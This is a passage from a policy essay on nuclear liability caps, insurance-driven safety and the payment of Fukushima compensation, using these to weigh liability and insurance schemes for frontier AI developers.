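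The accident record provides a rough check. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and two accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, did damage on the scale of hundreds of billions of dollars. This suggests that the chance of an accident that large is about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The American Nuclear Society puts Fukushima's damage above $200 billion. With those numbers and the American cap, the subsidy would be about $18 million per reactor-year, or a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

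Defenders of American reactors can fairly object that Chernobyl had a very different design and that the NRC required new safety measures after Fukushima. American operators' highest estimate of off-site costs is also much lower, at $56.8 billion. The subsidy for a large American reactor is probably between a few hundred thousand dollars and about $20 million a year. It is unlikely to be large enough to make nuclear power a bad investment by itself, but over a whole fleet it could exceed a billion dollars a year.

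### Does a guarantee cost anything if nobody claims?

The industry usually replies that taxpayers have paid nothing. The American Nuclear Society says the Act has benefited the public "at minimal cost to the taxpayer". Atomic Insights quotes the conclusion of *Does the US Subsidize Nuclear Power Insurance?* (Rothwell, 2002) that there has been "no direct subsidy" through the Act. Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told the Senate that electricity prices already include the cost of the coverage.

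These statements are true of the money spent and the insurance operators buy, but the subsidy is the cover above the cap, which operators don't buy. In *Regulation*, Heyes compares this subsidy to the government paying for a driver's car insurance, which saves the driver money whether or not the car crashes.

Cover worth billions of dollars can easily go unclaimed. If 95 reactors each received the $837,000 annual subsidy for fifty years, the total would be about $4 billion. With a 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster per reactor each year, there would still be a 95 per cent chance of no claims over that period.

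Supporters argue more convincingly that other energy sources also do harm they don't pay for. Heyes and Liston-Heyes cite a Canadian study that put the uncharged environmental cost of coal plants with scrubbers at 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, far above most of their nuclear estimates. The Swiss business federation adds that nobody insures against the worst possible collapse of a hydroelectric dam. If governments don't charge coal for its pollution, charging only nuclear power for its risk could push customers towards coal. This argument supports either accepting the subsidy or charging every energy source for its harm, but it doesn't show that the subsidy is worth zero.

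### The same calculation for a frontier developer

The formula works the same way for AI, although the inputs are much less certain. Suppose, for illustration, that a frontier developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion loss, and the law caps its liability at $20 billion. The loss above the cap is $480 billion, so the implicit subsidy is $480 million a year.

The cap's share of this depends on the developer's wealth. The next table assumes that the $20 billion is fully insured and that the disaster doesn't reduce the developer's assets.

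| Developer's assets | Subsidy from the cap | Subsidy from limited liability |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | None | $480 million |
| $300 billion | $280 million | $200 million |
| $1 trillion | $480 million | None |

For a company as rich as Alphabet, the whole subsidy would come from the cap. Nuclear experience is a poor guide here because few reactor owners have been rich enough to pay for a catastrophe.

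Legislators choose the cap, and accountants can estimate a developer's assets, at least before a disaster, but nobody can estimate well how likely the worst losses are or how large they would be. Reactor engineers can study how often pumps and valves fail and work out which combinations of failures would melt the fuel. A catastrophic AI failure might instead depend on what a criminal thinks of trying, or on how a new model behaves in untested situations. The probability could also change with every model a company releases, whereas a reactor's design stays much the same for decades.

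If the yearly probability of a catastrophe is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, and the loss is between $50 billion and $5 trillion, the subsidy under a $20 billion cap would be between $300,000 and $49.8 billion a year. That range is too wide for setting a sensible price. The calculation is still useful for comparing policies under the same assumptions. It also helps check whether someone who calls the risk negligible also thinks the cap is essential, since a guarantee above the cap should cost the developer very little if the chance of exceeding it really is negligible.

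### Charging for the guarantee

A government that promised to pay losses above the cap could charge the developer for the promise. With the illustrative inputs, the fee would be $480 million a year plus administrative costs. It would make the risk a business expense for the developer and compensate taxpayers for carrying it. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, proposes AI insurance patterned on Price-Anderson, with a pricing model and government oversight.

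Owners of large reactors once paid the same indemnity fee that owners of small reactors still pay. For a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, the fee was $90,000 a year for $500 million of cover. The government would have broken even if each reactor had required a full payout about once every 5,600 years. The fee depended on the reactor's size, so making a plant safer did not reduce it.

Britain's newer charge takes more account of risk. According to a government answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*, operators can buy a state indemnity for personal injury liabilities in the 10-to-30-year period, which insurers don't yet fully cover. The price depends on factors such as risk, the likely cost of claims, and the type of site. The government reviews the arrangement every year and regards it as a temporary measure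 until insurers can fill the gap.

Eberl and Jus suggest letting investors help set the price through catastrophe bonds, which pay extra interest but lose investors their money if a specified disaster happens. If a bond tied to one reactor had to pay 1 percentage point more than a safe bond, investors would be putting the yearly chance of a total loss at no more than about 1 per cent. A regulator could use such prices to charge each operator a fee for the much larger risk that society carries.

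Bonds would at least force investors to bet their own money on their estimates. For AI, though, investors might know as little as the insurers whose premiums misled the early nuclear researchers. A developer could also hide information about its models from both investors and insurers. Bond prices would be more useful for comparing how risky investors consider each developer than for measuring the chance of a $500 billion disaster.

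A price equal to the average loss would probably be too low, even if that loss were estimated correctly. The Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Loan Guarantees for the Construction of Nuclear Power Plants* explains that a private guarantor would normally charge more than a guarantee's expected cost to the budget, partly because losses during economic stress are especially painful. An AI catastrophe could easily cause such stress by shutting down banks or power grids just as the government had to find $480 billion.

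Charging no fee is itself a guess, and the one most favourable to the developer, although critics can reasonably say that any other figure would also be close to a guess. Legislators could start with a low fee and raise it for companies that refuse inspections or fail safety tests. If they believe AI's benefits deserve public support, they could pay a grant and still charge for the risk. Heyes argues for this approach to nuclear power because a grant has a visible cost and doesn't reward a company for being dangerous.

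An economist quoted by Econlib (2016) defends caps on the grounds that if people near a reactor expect full compensation, too many of them will live and build there, which makes an accident more costly. Charging the operator a fee would address this better than giving it a free guarantee, because the operator could pay for the full risk even if residents weren't fully compensated. The argument hardly applies to AI, since people can't avoid a cyberattack on their hospital by moving.

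Without a fee, taxpayers bear the $480 billion if the government compensates everyone after the disaster, and victims bear it if the government pays nothing. *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act* (2024), a critical piece by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, says taxpayers are liable for costs above the American cap. It adds "if ever", which is fair because Congress has made no binding promise to pay those costs for large reactors.

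The same uncertainty could make a fee unfair. If a government charged the developer $480 million a year but never promised to pay victims, the Treasury would collect money for a risk that other people bore. A smaller, binding guarantee would be fairer. For example, the government could promise to cover losses from $20 billion to $100 billion and charge $80 million a year. Victims would still bear $400 million of expected losses a year. The government could also charge the developer for those losses and divide the money among the people at risk, but in the United States each person would get little more than a dollar a year.

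## Whether caps and shared insurance weaken safety

The moral hazard objection to caps is that if the law limits an operator's liability, the operator saves nothing by making the very largest accidents less severe. Suppose a reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, and a better filter would cut the damage to $50 billion. The filter would be worth $5 million a year to society. But the American limit is about $16.3 billion, so the operators and their insurers would pay the same amount with or without it.

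A precaution that makes accidents rarer does save the industry money, but very little of the saving goes to the company that pays for the precaution. Suppose a backup pump would halve the chance of the same $100 billion accident. The pump is also worth $5 million a year, and current American rules divide that benefit as follows:

| Who benefits | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|
| The reactor's owner, through its own retrospective premium | $8,300 |
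| The insurance pool | $25,000 |
| The owners of the other 94 reactors | $780,000 |
| Victims, or taxpayers if Congress compensates them | $4.2 million |

The owner's saving is tiny because owners owe the same maximum of about $166 million per reactor, including the surcharge, whether or not that reactor caused the accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects the worst moral hazard from compensation funds that rely on a flat levy, such as the American oil spill fund with its fixed tax per barrel, and considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation. Congress could reduce the problem by charging the damaged reactor's owner more. If that owner owed ten shares instead of one, the pump would save the owner about $83,000 a year, provided the owner could still pay after the accident.

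The owner would also lose its reactor. If the reactor is worth $5 billion, the pump saves the owner another $250,000 a year on average, less whatever property insurance would cover. An owner weighing only these sums still wouldn't spend $1 million a year on the pump, though society would gain five times its cost.

The other owners have had a better reason to want the pump since Congress created the industry layer in 1975. But Trout points out that operators formed no effective body to police one another until after Three Mile Island, and doubts that shared payments after an accident are enough to make an industry cooperate on safety. The delay is fairly weak evidence, because the accident came only four years after the layer was created and owners then owed at most $5 million per reactor.

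### Is a high cap better than bankruptcy?

Trout's 2024 proposal for AI combined compulsory insurance with a liability cap higher than the developer's own wealth. This would leave more money for victims. It should also give the developer more reason to be careful, because the developer would pay for the danger every year through its premium.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and a new safety measure would halve that chance. Without insurance, the measure saves shareholders an average of $5 million a year, since they can't lose more than the $10 billion. If liability is instead capped at $20 billion and fully insured, and the premium matches the risk, the measure cuts the annual premium from $20 million to $10 million, which saves twice as much.

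This works only if the insurer's premiums reflect the safety measure. If they depend only on revenue, the developer still pays $20 million for the measure and saves nothing on liability, because the insurer would cover the whole bill after a disaster. The developer would then have less reason to be careful than if it were uninsured and its losses were limited by bankruptcy. To match the incentive under bankruptcy in this example, the insurer has to pass on at least half of the reduction in expected claims through lower premiums. With a $100 billion cap, it would have to pass on only a tenth, so a higher cap can make up for premiums that only partly reflect safety.

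The evidence from pollution insurance partly favours Trout. The studies Trout collects suggest that insurance has sometimes made firms more careless about small, frequent pollution, but has tended to reduce catastrophic spills and leaks from storage tanks.

Trout gives no data for the further claim that a cap far above $200 billion would not make developers more careful. The claim depends on developers running out of useful precautions. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. An accurate premium would be $20 million a year with a $200 billion cap and $100 million with full cover. A measure that removed the risk for $60 million a year would pay for itself only with full cover. If every useful measure costs less than $20 million a year, Trout is right, but nobody knows enough about the cost of preventing AI disasters to say whether that is the case.

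Trout also counts reduced activity as a drawback of a higher cap. But the 2025 article argues that competition plausibly leads developers to release products faster and more widely than is good for society. If so, discouraging some activity would be a benefit of a higher cap.

### How nuclear insurers and operators watch one another

American Nuclear Insurers, the liability pool, employs its own nuclear engineers. They inspect plants, recommend improvements and give each site an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to its premium. Their work also covers workers' radiation protection and routine releases, both plausible sources of claims. According to the pool's *Engineering for Safety*, these inspections are independent of those by the NRC and the industry's own inspection body, though the three keep in touch to avoid duplicating work.

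The surcharge probably has little effect by itself. A 20 per cent surcharge on the average $1.1 million premium would be $220,000 a year, which a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns in less than five hours if its electricity sells for 5 cents a kilowatt-hour.

Operators also insure one another through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. It covers property risks, including damage to the plants. If one member runs its plant badly, the others may have to pay for the losses, so members have a direct reason to care how the others run theirs.

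To buy a NEIL policy, an operator must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after Three Mile Island. INPO inspects plants, spreads good practices and grades operators, and the grades also affect their NEIL premiums. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to harsh but private reviews and the involvement of every operator's top executives. Chief executives don't want their peers to see that they run the worst plant. When one company ignored INPO's warnings, INPO shared them with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

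But an industry that shares a reputation also has a reason to hide its failures. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and the case began to reveal damaging information about both companies. According to Trout, they settled abruptly under pressure from other nuclear operators, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

### What made American reactors safer?

American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent by 2010. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that serious safety incidents have also fallen by more than a factor of ten, and gives insurers much of the credit. However, there is little evidence that insurers caused the improvement.

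Much of what outsiders know about INPO comes from *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1996 case study by Joseph Rees. According to Trout, Rees found that INPO was very effective, mainly through peer pressure, because operators had realised that one company's accident could ruin them all. A case study can show how INPO changed particular companies, but not how safe they would have become without it.

John Gudgel's doctoral dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), used case studies and statistics to compare nuclear power, environmental pollution and healthcare cybersecurity, and concluded that insurance can improve safety. For nuclear power, Gudgel found that the pool's engineering ratings correlated with NRC reports and with INPO's safety index, which is normally private. Gudgel's *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US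 commercial nuclear power* (2023) also relates liability and property premiums to measures of nuclear safety.

The correlation is good evidence that the insurers can tell a well-run plant from a badly run one. It doesn't show that their surcharges made any plant better, and it would look much the same if their engineers had relied on the NRC's reports.

Liability insurers had covered American reactors for more than twenty years when Three Mile Island melted down, so the timing doesn't support the claim that they made reactors safer either. Trout admits that the sceptics have a point, but suggests that mutuals do better than insurers owned by investors. However, INPO, NEIL and tougher government regulation all followed the accident, so comparing safety before and after it can't separate their effects.

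There are at least three other explanations for the improvement:

- **Regulation:** The NRC can take away a licence, and Trout cites research arguing that self-regulation lasts only while the government threatens to do more.
- **Plant ownership:** Good maintenance prevents accidents and also keeps a reactor running. Raising a 1,000-megawatt reactor's output from 60 to 90 per cent of capacity earns about $130 million more a year at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, over a hundred times the average liability premium.
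- **Shared reputation:** Operators had seen one accident turn the public and regulators against the whole industry.

Jack Devanney, a blogger who considers INPO a bloated monopoly, stresses that it belongs to the plant owners, not the insurers. Devanney thinks INPO's real motive is fear of a trillion-dollar claim after a radioactive release. Under the American cap, operators of large reactors wouldn't owe anything close to that much, so fear of closure seems a better explanation.

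Income from running the plants, the NRC and fear of closure together probably did more for safety than liability premiums. NEIL's main contribution may have been requiring insured operators to belong to INPO, which made it hard for a careless operator to avoid inspection.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurers have a reason to reduce risk once they have sold a policy, because they keep the money they would have paid in claims. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* describes the resulting safety requirements as privatised regulation. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more doubtful. One of their objections, which Trout accepts, is that an insurer that pays to make a client safer may lose that client to a rival that can charge less because it didn't pay for the work. They also argue that a deductible, the part of a loss the client must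 pay, is an absence of insurance, so it can restore some of the care that insurance took away but doesn't make the client safer than it was without a policy.

Cyber insurance is the sceptics' strongest example. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market, hoping that insurers would learn which defences worked and offer discounts for them. The market grew, but *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that it did little to improve security. Most insurers relied on questionnaires. A company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts.

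Cyber insurers couldn't measure security well, so most set premiums by revenue and industry. As a result, a company that spent more on security usually got no discount. Insurers also failed to foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and afterwards doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

Insurers sometimes reduced their legal risk in ways that made it harder to learn how to prevent cyberattacks. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that the lawyers insurers supply after a breach may not want anyone to record which defences were in place, in case the victims use the information in court.

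Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan clients' systems continuously and broadly agree on requiring some defences, including multi-factor authentication. Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, claims came to only 32 per cent of premiums across the industry. This shows that insurers charged enough, but not that their clients became safer. A better argument is that even a crude premium rises as a company grows, which discourages it from expanding a dangerous activity too far.

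Strict liability could reduce the problem with lawyers, because a victim wouldn't need to prove carelessness. But it wouldn't eliminate the problem for AI, because a developer's records might be the only proof that its model caused the harm, and an insurer could still save money by making sure nobody wrote them.

### Does frontier AI meet Trout's conditions?

Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, but says that this research came first and that the company didn't fund it. The 2025 article argues that insurance can make an industry safer when companies are already taking too little care and the insurer has the means and motive to correct this. The table breaks the argument into narrower conditions and compares each with frontier AI today.

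| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies take too little care on their own | Probably | They race for customers, share safety research that rivals can use, and may expect a government rescue |
| There are a few large policyholders | Yes | Only a handful of companies train the most capable models |
| The insurer could lose a lot of money | No | Insurers avoid large policies for AI catastrophes |
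| Liability is clear and strict | No | American law on developers' liability is unsettled |
| Harm appears soon after the mistake | Sometimes | Failures can be immediate, but criminals may misuse a published model years later |
| Most losses are accidents | Uncertain | Some of the worst scenarios involve deliberate attacks |
| Insurers can recognise the danger in advance | Partly | They know about some threats, but new models may create others |
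| One specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, covers the industry | No | Several start-ups and general insurers compete |
| The insurer is independent of the company | Not for the largest | Google and Microsoft can insure themselves through subsidiaries |

Legislators could change several of these answers by making liability strict, requiring large policies and forbidding developers from using their own subsidiaries to meet the requirement. Trout recommends all three, and says people in the industry report that policies above roughly $100 million get far more of an insurer's attention. *The Dark Side of Insurance* raises the concern that insurers may prefer to keep long-term risks high. Compulsory insurance would partly address this, because customers couldn't drop their policies once the danger fell. For now, though, insurers are pulling back from AI, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat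 from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes them as "regulating by withdrawal".

Legislators can do less about how quickly the technology changes. Trout's best evidence that insurers can handle a new danger comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers put the chance of a serious reactor accident at roughly 1 in 400 per reactor-year. The government's main estimate at the time was 1 in 20,000, and a later study of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

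That success may owe something to caution. Nuclear insurers charged extra because they knew so little about the risk, so their premiums would have looked wise if reactors proved dangerous and too high if they didn't. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island. At a rate of 1 in 400 reactor-years, they should have had at least ten more serious accidents, but no power reactor has melted down. Either reactors became much safer or the insurers were too pessimistic.

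Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before September 2001, they usually included it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers price known dangers fairly well, even with little data, but fail when they haven't thought of a danger. For AI, an insurer could plan for a model that helps criminals break into hospitals, but its premium and inspections would probably not account for a kind of failure that nobody has imagined.

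### What could an AI insurer inspect?

An AI insurer would have a large advantage over a nuclear insurer because it could try to make the product fail. Testers can spend weeks trying to make a model help with a cyberattack, and can repeat the test after each update, whereas nobody can melt down a working reactor to see what happens. Trout suggests that insurers could also refuse cover until a developer adopts safeguards such as protection against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions make a model misbehave.

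Ordinary security would be easier for an insurer to check, because doing so requires no theory of machine intelligence. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13 per cent of the companies surveyed had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 per cent of those lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. An insurer could find out who can copy a model's weights, whether anyone would notice, and whether the company keeps logs. It could also check whether staff can delay a release when a safety test goes badly.

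The model itself is hard to judge. A test covers only the attacks the testers tried, and its result goes out of date when the developer releases a new model. Most of the relevant experts also work for the developers. Trout proposes a mutual insurer that borrows engineers from its members, as the nuclear industry has done. This would bring in expertise, but a developer may not want a rival's engineer looking through its unreleased models.

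The same rivalry could stop developers from sharing information about accidents. When a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down in 1979, other utilities gained few customers and suffered from the bad publicity. If an AI developer has a serious accident, however, its business clients can switch to a competitor the same week. Reporting a near miss might also reveal how an unreleased model works, and plaintiffs could use a written report in court.

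If a handful of frontier developers shared their losses, each would pay a far larger share than the owner of a single reactor does. Each would therefore have a much stronger reason to be careful and to watch the others. A small group is also easier to organise, and Trout notes that federal law already exempts insurers from many antitrust rules, though not from those against boycotts.

Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as the beginnings of an AI version of INPO, but thinks it has a very long way to go. Developers would probably share attack methods and software flaws first, since these threaten all of them and don't embarrass any one of them. They have much less reason to volunteer their own mistakes, so governments would probably have to require those reports. Schwarcz and Wolff favour mandatory reporting because the United States spent two decades hoping that cyber insurers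 would collect incident data, and then passed a reporting law anyway.

INPO could also threaten to tell the NRC, which could shut a plant down. American frontier AI developers have no comparable licence to lose. A mutual could threaten to cancel a careless member's insurance, but the threat would be much weaker if the member could legally operate without it.

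## How Fukushima's victims were paid

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami into the Fukushima No. 1 nuclear plant on Japan's north-east coast, and three reactors melted down. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), had unlimited liability. By August 2026 it had paid about 11.74 trillion yen (about $74 billion) in compensation. This and all later conversions use the April 2026 rate of 159.49 yen to the dollar given in Japan IR's *Certification of Revision of the Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026). The cover TEPCO held before the accident supplied less than 2 per cent of the compensation. The government advanced nearly all the rest and may not recover it until the 2060s.

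### Unlimited liability with 120 billion yen of cover

Japan's liability law of 1961 makes the operator strictly liable and directs all claims to it. In 2011 an operator had to hold 120 billion yen (about $750 million) of cover for a large site. Private insurers sold this cover for ordinary accidents but excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so operators paid the government a fee to cover those under a separate indemnity contract.

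The law also exempted operators from liability if a "grave natural disaster of an exceptional character" caused the accident, and the earthquake, one of the largest ever recorded, at least plausibly qualified. If the exemption had applied, victims would have depended on whatever relief the government chose to give them. The government treated TEPCO as liable anyway, and so have the courts. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court again held the company liable regardless of negligence, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026).

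TEPCO collected 188.9 billion yen under its indemnity contract (TEPCO, *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation*, 2026). This is more than the cover for one site, presumably because the accident also affected the nearby Fukushima No. 2 plant. By 25 April 2025 TEPCO had paid out 11.55 trillion yen (TEPCO, *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage*, 2025), of which the indemnity covered 1.6 per cent.

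The Japan Times (2018) put the payments at more than 8 trillion yen by March 2018, seven years after the accident. At that average pace, the 188.9 billion yen would have lasted about two months. The government help promised in the 1961 law had no stated amount or source, so Japan had to work out both while people were living in shelters.

### Where the other 11.5 trillion yen came from

In 2011 Japan created a public body, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, to keep TEPCO supplied with money for victims. It works like this:

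1. The government gives the Corporation special bonds, which the Corporation can exchange for cash whenever it needs to.
2. TEPCO works out what it is about to pay claimants and asks the Corporation for the money.
3. The Corporation cashes some of the bonds. The government borrows the cash from banks, in loans that last one year.
4. The Corporation passes the cash to TEPCO as a grant, and TEPCO pays the claimants.
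5. The Corporation collects yearly contributions from TEPCO and the other nuclear operators, and pays its profits to the treasury. It is also supposed to sell its TEPCO shares at a profit.

In July 2026, TEPCO expected that by the end of August its total payments would exceed the money it had received, so it made its 171st request and received another 5.8 billion yen. It was still receiving grants in late November, according to its list of announcements (TEPCO 2026).

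Since the money comes as grants, TEPCO doesn't carry 11.5 trillion yen of debt to the government on its books. Instead, it must pay whatever contributions the Corporation sets each year with ministers' approval. This kept the company solvent, but it also means TEPCO has no deadline for paying the money back.

The government has repeatedly underestimated how much the Corporation would need. It raised the limit on the bonds from 5 trillion yen to 9 trillion, then 13.5 trillion, and now 15.4 trillion. The latest figures come from a November 2026 report by Japan's Board of Audit, which checks the government's accounts, as described by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). TEPCO's estimate of its total compensation bill grew from 12.3 trillion yen in August 2021 to 13.8 trillion in March 2026, and the Board expects it to keep growing.

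About a third of the money TEPCO has paid went to cleaning up land rather than to victims. By March 2026 it had paid 11.68 trillion yen, of which 7.94 trillion went to residents and businesses and 3.74 trillion reimbursed public bodies for decontamination and for storing contaminated soil. These figures exclude the cost of dismantling the wrecked reactors.

### Who repays the government

By March 2026 TEPCO had received 11.50 trillion yen through the Corporation, which had returned 3.58 trillion to the treasury. The remaining 7.92 trillion is supposed to come from four sources.

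The nuclear operators together pay a general contribution of 194.6 billion yen a year. TEPCO's share is 67.5 billion, so companies not involved in the accident pay 127.1 billion, or 65 per cent. *Study*, a news report on an earlier audit, explains that this money comes from electricity charges across Japan, so a household in Osaka is helping to pay for an accident at Tokyo's power company. The best defence of this is that the Corporation would also help any of the other operators after an accident. But they joined the arrangement after the disaster, so they are also paying for a loss that had already happened.

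Only TEPCO pays a special contribution, which depends on its financial performance. It paid nothing for the 2022 financial year, when high fuel prices caused a loss. It then paid 230 billion yen for 2023, 70 billion for 2024 and 40 billion for 2025. The Board of Audit has told the Corporation to explain its reasons when it requires no special contribution.

The government also pays the Corporation for the cost of storing contaminated soil. The Corporation counts this money towards what it returns to the treasury, so the government is repaying itself for this part.

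The last source is TEPCO's shares. The plan is to sell them at an average of 1,500 yen each, for a profit of 4 trillion yen, but the average price in the 2025 financial year was 614.9 yen. The Corporation hasn't sold any. The Corporation and TEPCO admit in their joint business plan, *第五次総合特別事業計画* (原子力損害賠償・廃炉等支援機構、東京電力ホールディングス, 2026), that they currently see no way to make the 4 trillion yen.

The Board calculated when the government would recover the full 15.4 trillion yen under different assumptions. The last column below shows what remains after subtracting TEPCO's contributions and the share profits. Other utilities' customers and the state pay most of this remainder.

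| Assumption | Recovery ends | TEPCO's contributions | Profit on shares | Left for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both targets met | 2050 | 5.1 trillion yen | 4.0 trillion yen | 6.3 trillion yen |
| Special contribution stays at 40 billion yen a year | 2054 | 4.5 trillion yen | 4.0 trillion yen | 6.9 trillion yen |
| Share price stays at its 2025 average | 2059 | 6.6 trillion yen | 1.0 trillion yen | 7.8 trillion yen |
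| Neither improves | 2065 | 5.6 trillion yen | 1.0 trillion yen | 8.7 trillion yen |

Even if everything goes to plan, TEPCO's contributions repay only a third of the money. If neither the share price nor the special contribution improves, others pay more than half. A low special contribution also reduces TEPCO's total payments by 609 billion yen, because the other operators keep contributing for four more years.

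The 2050 date looks optimistic. TEPCO aims to set aside about 500 billion yen a year, 200 billion for compensation and 300 billion for dismantling the reactors, but it averaged 427 billion between 2017 and 2024. Its spending on operations and investment has exceeded its income every year since 2018. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss* (2026) reports that the company made an operating profit of 337.6 billion yen in the year to March 2026, but a net loss of 454.2 billion because of more than 900 billion yen in charges for dismantling the plant.

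### The interest bill

Taxpayers, not TEPCO, pay the interest on the government's bank loans. The Board of Audit leaves this cost out of its dates for recovering the money.

For years the interest cost was small. In 2013 the Board estimated that recovering 5 trillion yen could take 31 years and cost 79.4 billion yen in interest (The Japan Times, 2013). *Board of Audit*, a news report from the time, says that the estimate assumed an interest rate of 0.1 per cent and that the Board warned the cost would rise if rates did. As the amount of aid grew, the Board raised its estimate to 126.4 billion yen when the limit was 9 trillion, according to *¥189 billion in public money spent on Fukushima cleanup so far*, and to 218 billion when it was 13.5 trillion.

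The Bank of Japan ended its negative interest rate policy in March 2024. By March 2026 the government was paying average interest of 1.287 per cent, or 101.9 billion yen a year, which is more than the Board had expected it to pay over all 31 years.

The government had paid only 50.8 billion yen in interest up to March 2026, so most of the cost is still to come. If the debt fell steadily from 7.92 trillion yen to zero by 2050 and the interest rate stayed the same, taxpayers would pay roughly 1.3 trillion yen, or about 2 trillion if repayment took until 2065. The government keeps a reserve for this interest and added 71.5 billion yen to it in April 2026, but the Board expects it to run out by June 2027.

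### Why Japan kept TEPCO alive

Japan could have let TEPCO go bankrupt. Its shareholders would probably have lost everything, and its lenders would have shared the losses. Critics of the rescue can argue that this would have been fairer to taxpayers and a better warning to other companies. Under the rescue, shareholders kept part of their investment, although TEPCO's market value fell from about $40 billion just before the accident to $6.5 billion in April 2026, partly because the yen weakened.

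The argument for the rescue is that if TEPCO had gone bankrupt, victims would have had to compete with banks and bondholders for its remaining assets. The company also supplied electricity to Tokyo, and someone had to manage the melted reactors. If TEPCO kept operating, it could contribute to compensation for decades, whereas selling its assets would have raised money only once.

The rescue was probably the better choice for victims, because they have received far more than TEPCO was worth. The government also got control in return. The Corporation holds more than half of TEPCO's voting rights, sends its own staff to work there, and must approve any reorganisation in advance. But Japan could have protected victims without protecting shareholders, for example by guaranteeing the compensation and putting the company through bankruptcy.

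### How people claimed

A government committee of experts publishes guidelines on which losses TEPCO should pay for. Most victims then claim directly from the company. By April 2025 TEPCO had received about 3.9 million claims and settled 3.6 million of them. One person can make several claims, so the number of claimants is smaller.

| Type of claim | Received | Settled | Paid | Average per settled claim |
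|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1,283,000 | 1,129,000 | 3.54 trillion yen | 3.1 million yen |
| Individuals, for voluntary evacuation | 2,056,000 | 1,986,000 | 447 billion yen | 225,000 yen |
| Businesses and public bodies, including decontamination | 582,000 | 496,000 | 7.41 trillion yen | 14.9 million yen |

TEPCO had also made 155.5 billion yen of provisional payments, which gave people some money before it settled their claims.

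TEPCO could not have settled millions of claims if each victim had needed a trial. Guidelines let it treat similar people alike, and strict liability removed any argument about fault. But a standard payment can be too low for a whole group of people, and correcting it can take years.

After several groups of victims won final court judgments, the committee widened its guidelines on mental distress in December 2022, almost twelve years after the accident. TEPCO began taking the new claims in April 2023 and estimated that it owed 1.48 million people 385 billion yen, or about 260,000 yen each. By March 2026 it had paid 1.37 million of those people. It still hadn't sent claim forms to about 60,000 people, mostly because it didn't know where they lived.

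People who reject TEPCO's offer can go to mediation or sue. Mediators propose a settlement but can't impose one. TEPCO has pledged to respect their proposals, to pay every last victim and to pay quickly. A 2023 review by the Corporation found that TEPCO was following these pledges but needed to be more accurate and consider each person's circumstances more closely.

New claims keep arising. In August 2023 TEPCO began releasing treated radioactive water into the sea, and some countries restricted imports of Japanese seafood. By March 2026 the company had paid more than 90 billion yen on about 1,100 claims for the resulting losses. In twelve cases it deducted a total of 433 million yen because the businesses had received government subsidies to find new customers for scallops and sea cucumbers. The economy ministry had said the subsidies weren't meant to make up for losses, and 日本時事新聞 reports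 that TEPCO later accepted that the deductions were unnecessary.

### Voluntary evacuees and lost communities

Some families left home even though they lived outside the official evacuation zones. Akiko Morimatsu took her child from Koriyama, in Fukushima Prefecture, to Osaka. Japan calls such people voluntary evacuees, and how much TEPCO owes them has been one of the hardest compensation questions.

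The argument for paying voluntary evacuees less is that the government didn't order them to leave, and many of their neighbours stayed. There are also many of them, and paying another million yen on each of the 1.99 million settled claims would cost about 2 trillion yen. On the other side, a parent in March 2011 couldn't know how far the radiation would spread, and leaving with a small child was hardly unreasonable after three meltdowns. The costs of a second home, a lost job or a divided family don't depend on which side of an official boundary someone lived.

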